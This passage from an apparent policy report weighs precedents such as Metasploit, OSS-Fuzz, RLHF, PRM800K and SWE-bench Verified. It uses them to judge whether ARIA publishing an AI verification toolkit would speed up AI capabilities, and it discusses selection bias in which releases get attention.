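ARIA would pay for its tasks with public money, so no lab would own them. It could still recreate the problem if it gave a few labs early access or let one help write the tasks in exchange for funding. If it keeps any tasks private, it should publish from the first day who can see them, who paid for them, and what those people have promised in writing. An open release avoids favouritism because every lab gets the same files on the same day.

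### Metasploit and OSS-Fuzz

Computer security has a longer history with tools that help both attackers and defenders. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore first released in 2003, is a free collection of ready-made programs, called exploits, that break into computers through known flaws. It is meant for testing. A security team can run an exploit before and after installing a fix to see whether the fix worked. An attacker can run the same exploit without the skill needed to write it.

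Metasploit's net effect is difficult to measure. Systems that forecast which flaws attackers will use, such as the public Exploit Prediction Scoring System, treat a Metasploit module as a sign of higher risk. That doesn't prove that modules cause attacks, because people write them for flaws that are already attractive to attackers or already under attack. A researcher would need to compare similar flaws, some of which got a module early for an unrelated reason, such as a volunteer having free time. The study would also have to count the systems that owners fixed because a module alarmed them, a benefit that a count of attacks using Metasploit would leave out.

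Google started OSS-Fuzz for defenders in 2016, two years after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from a large share of the world's web servers. The service runs fuzzers, such as AFL and libFuzzer, on important open-source projects for free. The fuzzers are publicly available, so attackers can run them on the same code. But Google has far more computing power than most attackers, and it reports what it finds to the maintainers, who normally get up to 90 days to fix a bug before the report becomes public. By May 2025, Google credited the service with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in about 1,000 projects.

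These totals don't show how many of the bugs maintainers would have found by other means, or how many an attacker would have used. But they count repairs as well as discoveries, and most of the other releases have no such count. A maintainer who receives an input that crashes the program can reproduce the problem immediately, which makes the report easier to act on than a description of a suspected flaw.

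OSS-Fuzz later helped with formal verification, a use its designers could hardly have planned. Anthropic and Theorem based their proofs on its fuzz tests, which volunteers and companies had written over many years to find bugs. The tests formed a public collection of modest specifications that became valuable once models could prove them, and nearly all the work of choosing what to check had already been done.

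Fuzzers differ from Metasploit mostly in what the publisher gives away. An exploit works immediately against anyone who has not installed the fix, whereas a fuzzer has to find a flaw first, and the defender with the most computers has a good chance of finding it before an attacker does. A proof checker is more like a fuzzer, but a failed proof that points to a flaw in a widely used product is more like an exploit, and the 90-day rule is a sensible model for handling it.

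### Releases that nobody talks about

People discuss these cases because the releases had visible effects. Researchers have published thousands of safety papers, datasets and programs, and most had no visible effect on AI capabilities or on safety. A list of famous examples therefore exaggerates how often a release has large effects.

The distortion can be severe. If five of 100 releases noticeably speed up AI, and people write about 80% of those five but only 2% of the rest, they will discuss four releases that had an effect and about two that did not. A reader of those discussions would conclude that two-thirds of safety releases speed up AI, when the true figure is one in 20.

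Secrecy at the labs creates the opposite bias. If a lab trained its best model on a public dataset and said nothing, the release would appear to have had no effect. We know that H3 drew on Anthropic's research because academics wrote the paper and cited that research. A company team might have done the same work without publishing it. Nor can anyone study what would have happened if MIRI and others had published the work they kept private. A researcher could get a fairer picture by listing every dataset that safety teams released in a given year, famous or not, and asking the labs in confidence which ones they had used.

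### The closest precedents for a verification toolkit

| Release | Stated purpose | Main users | What they did with it | Evidence about what would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (method, 2017) | Make human feedback practical, so that people could study harder alignment problems | AI labs | Trained chat assistants | Informed guesses about ChatGPT's effect, from 1 to 16 weeks; two confounded comparisons of chatbots |
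| PRM800K (labels, 2023) | Encourage alignment research on scoring each step | Academics and model developers | Trained scorers for mathematics; reused its test questions as a benchmark | No direct comparison; automated labels followed within about a year |
| Induction heads (findings, 2022) | Understand models in order to make them safer | Interpretability researchers, designers of new models | Studied models; designed H3 and Hyena | An older design got most of H3's advantage over attention once it had two attention layers |
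| SWE-bench Verified (tasks and tests, 2024) | Measure a possible risk | AI labs | Compared and advertised models | The repairs and an earlier benchmark were already public |
| FrontierMath (private tasks, 2024) | Measure mathematical ability | Epoch AI, OpenAI | Tested models | OpenAI denies using it to guide o3; outsiders could not check |
| Metasploit (exploits, 2003) | Test one's own defences | Security testers, attackers | Tested fixes; broke into systems | Modules go with higher risk, but cause and effect are hard to separate |
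| OSS-Fuzz (service and open fuzzers, 2016) | Find bugs before attackers do | Open-source maintainers | Repaired bugs; supplied specifications for proofs | Many recorded repairs, with no comparison group |

ARIA's toolkit most resembles PRM800K and SWE-bench Verified. It would consist of a scorer and a set of tasks, which a lab could connect to its training software with little thought about the ideas behind them. RLHF is a weaker precedent, though people cite it most often, because it gave labs a new method and ARIA's toolkit would not.

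If the toolkit follows those two precedents, labs will adopt it quickly where it suits them, and any set of tasks will be out of date within about two years. Small developers will save more time than frontier labs. Faults in the tasks will affect everyone who uses them and may take a long time to find. We have no measurement from either precedent of how much sooner any ability arrived, so they justify expecting modest acceleration, not claiming there would be none.

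PRM800K and SWE-bench Verified differ from a task generator in two ways. They were fixed collections on subjects in which labs had plenty of other material, whereas a generator could keep producing new tasks, and ARIA hopes to cover physical systems, for which labs have almost no material. The two precedents may therefore understate the effect on labs. The second difference favours publishing. Once models had memorised the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a high score was no longer good evidence of ability, but a memorised proof is still valid. An engineer who needs a safe controller can use the proof however the model produced it, provided that the specification is right. OSS-Fuzz is the better precedent for that kind of use, and its record of repairs is the strongest evidence here that an open tool can help defenders at scale.
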